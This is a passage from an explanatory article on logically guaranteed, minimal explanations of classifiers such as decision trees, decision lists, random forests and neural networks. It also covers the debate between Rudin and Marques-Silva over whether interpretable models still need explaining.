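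These results are compatible with those of Izza and colleagues, who counted a path as redundant if it had even one unnecessary feature. In IAI's tree for the Adult dataset, a third of the paths were redundant, and on average a quarter of the features on those paths were unnecessary. If the paths are of similar length, only about 8% of the features over all paths were unnecessary.

Removing redundancy makes the explanations from some trees much shorter. In ITI's tree for a thyroid dataset, one path had a length of 40, but its minimal explanations contained only five or six features. Part of this reduction comes from counting each feature once, because ITI can test a feature several times on a path. Removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds per IAI tree on average, while learning the tree took 70 seconds.

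### Long explanations, impossible inputs and large networks

A minimal explanation can still be too long to read. On one of the datasets used by Marquis and colleagues, explanations averaged 37.4 conditions, and removing the redundant ones did not lower that average. They cite the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold about seven items in mind.

One remedy is to accept explanations that are only probably sufficient. Ivo's full explanation is his guarantor and his job, but the guarantor alone leads to approval in three of the four possible cases, which might be good enough. However, the deletion algorithm depends on a larger set never being less sufficient than a smaller one, and this is no longer true. Adding the true fact that Ivo has not repaid a loan means the tree approves only two applications in four. Testing one input at a time therefore no longer guarantees a minimal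 result.

Abductive explanations also assume that every combination of inputs is possible. Suppose the bank accepts guarantors only for people with steady jobs. Having a guarantor is then enough to explain Ivo's approval, because it implies that he has a steady job. Without this rule, a program adds the job to the explanation to cover an application that the bank could never receive. A solver can take the rule as another hard constraint, but someone has to know the rule and write it down.

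The amount of computation needed to find an explanation depends on the type of classifier. According to Marques-Silva, programs can find one in polynomial time for decision trees and several other types. For *random forests*, which combine the votes of many trees, the problem is hard in theory, but solvers can solve fairly complex cases. Marquis and colleagues had already computed explanations for a forest of 100 trees on a dataset with 54,877 true/false features.

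Full abductive explanations still cannot be computed for large neural networks. The first experiments with them on neural networks date from 2019, and Marques-Silva reports "no observable improvements since then". Researchers have instead tried two weaker guarantees.

*Distance-restricted* explanations have to hold only for inputs close to the one in question. This makes the problem more like checking whether a small change can alter a network's output, for which specialised solvers exist. However, the explanation may leave out important reasons. For a loan applicant with all three advantages, no single change leads to a refusal, so if "close" means at most one change, the minimal explanation is the empty set.

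*Sample-based* explanations have to hold only for a set of recorded inputs, such as the training data. They work for any classifier because computing them requires only the classifier's outputs. But they can be wrong for inputs outside the sample, so they lack the guarantee that distinguishes logical explanations from LIME.

### Whether interpretable models need explaining

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid these difficulties by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Her *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that post-hoc explanations are often unreliable, whereas interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with five colleagues, adds that any approximation of a black box must be imperfect,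 because a perfect one could replace the black box. Ribeiro and colleagues agree that interpretable models are sometimes just as accurate, but think that allowing only such models would be a severe limitation in many applications.

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) reply that interpretable models need explaining too. They call a model comprehensible only if a person can inspect it and find a set of features that is sufficient and minimal. Decision trees often fail this test because their paths contain redundant features.

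Their argument is stronger for *decision lists*, which apply the first rule whose condition holds. In one of their examples, the first rule outputs 1 if x₁ and x₃ are true, and the second outputs 0 if x₂, x₄ and x₆ are true. For an input that triggers the second rule, the obvious explanation, that x₂, x₄ and x₆ are true, is wrong because the first rule would apply instead if x₁ and x₃ were also true. A correct minimal explanation is that x₃ is false and x₄ and x₆ are true. It doesn't need x₂, because a later rule outputs 0 whenever x₄ and x₆ are true. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to the inputs would alter a decision list's output.

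This reply does not refute Rudin's main claim as applied to trees. A path is always sufficient for its output, so reading it gives a faithful reason, though perhaps a longer one than necessary. Marques-Silva's later statement that proposals to use interpretable models "have also been largely discredited" is therefore too strong. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still see good reason to use such models, because logical methods can explain them efficiently.

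Part of the disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used the word for many different properties, and questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Rudin uses the word to mean that people can see how a model computes its output, while Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use it to mean that people can extract a minimal reason from the model.

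The two sides have since moved closer together. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), which Rudin co-authored, points out that many different trees can compute the same outputs. It proposes a logical representation that does not depend on which of these trees a learning program produces. For the loan classifier, that representation could be the formula "x₂, or both x₁ and x₃".

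*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) responds with a faster way to test whether two trees always agree. The test compares each path in one tree with each path in the other that has a different output. The trees disagree on any input that could follow both paths, and they are equivalent if no such input exists. The test would confirm that asking about the repaid loan first does not change any of the bank's decisions.

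### Do people do better with a transparent model?

Neither side of this debate relies on evidence about readers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) provides some from a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some saw the weights, and others only the model's predictions.

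People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not find that people followed a transparent model's predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were less likely to notice and correct it. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded these participants.

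This is evidence against assuming that a transparent model automatically leads to better decisions, but it supports Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's preference for short explanations only indirectly. The experiments varied the number of features in the whole model, while an abductive explanation removes irrelevant features from the account of a single decision. They also used weighted sums, which give every feature some influence on every prediction. Nobody in these experiments had to read a reason like Hana's missing guarantor, which had no influence on her approval.
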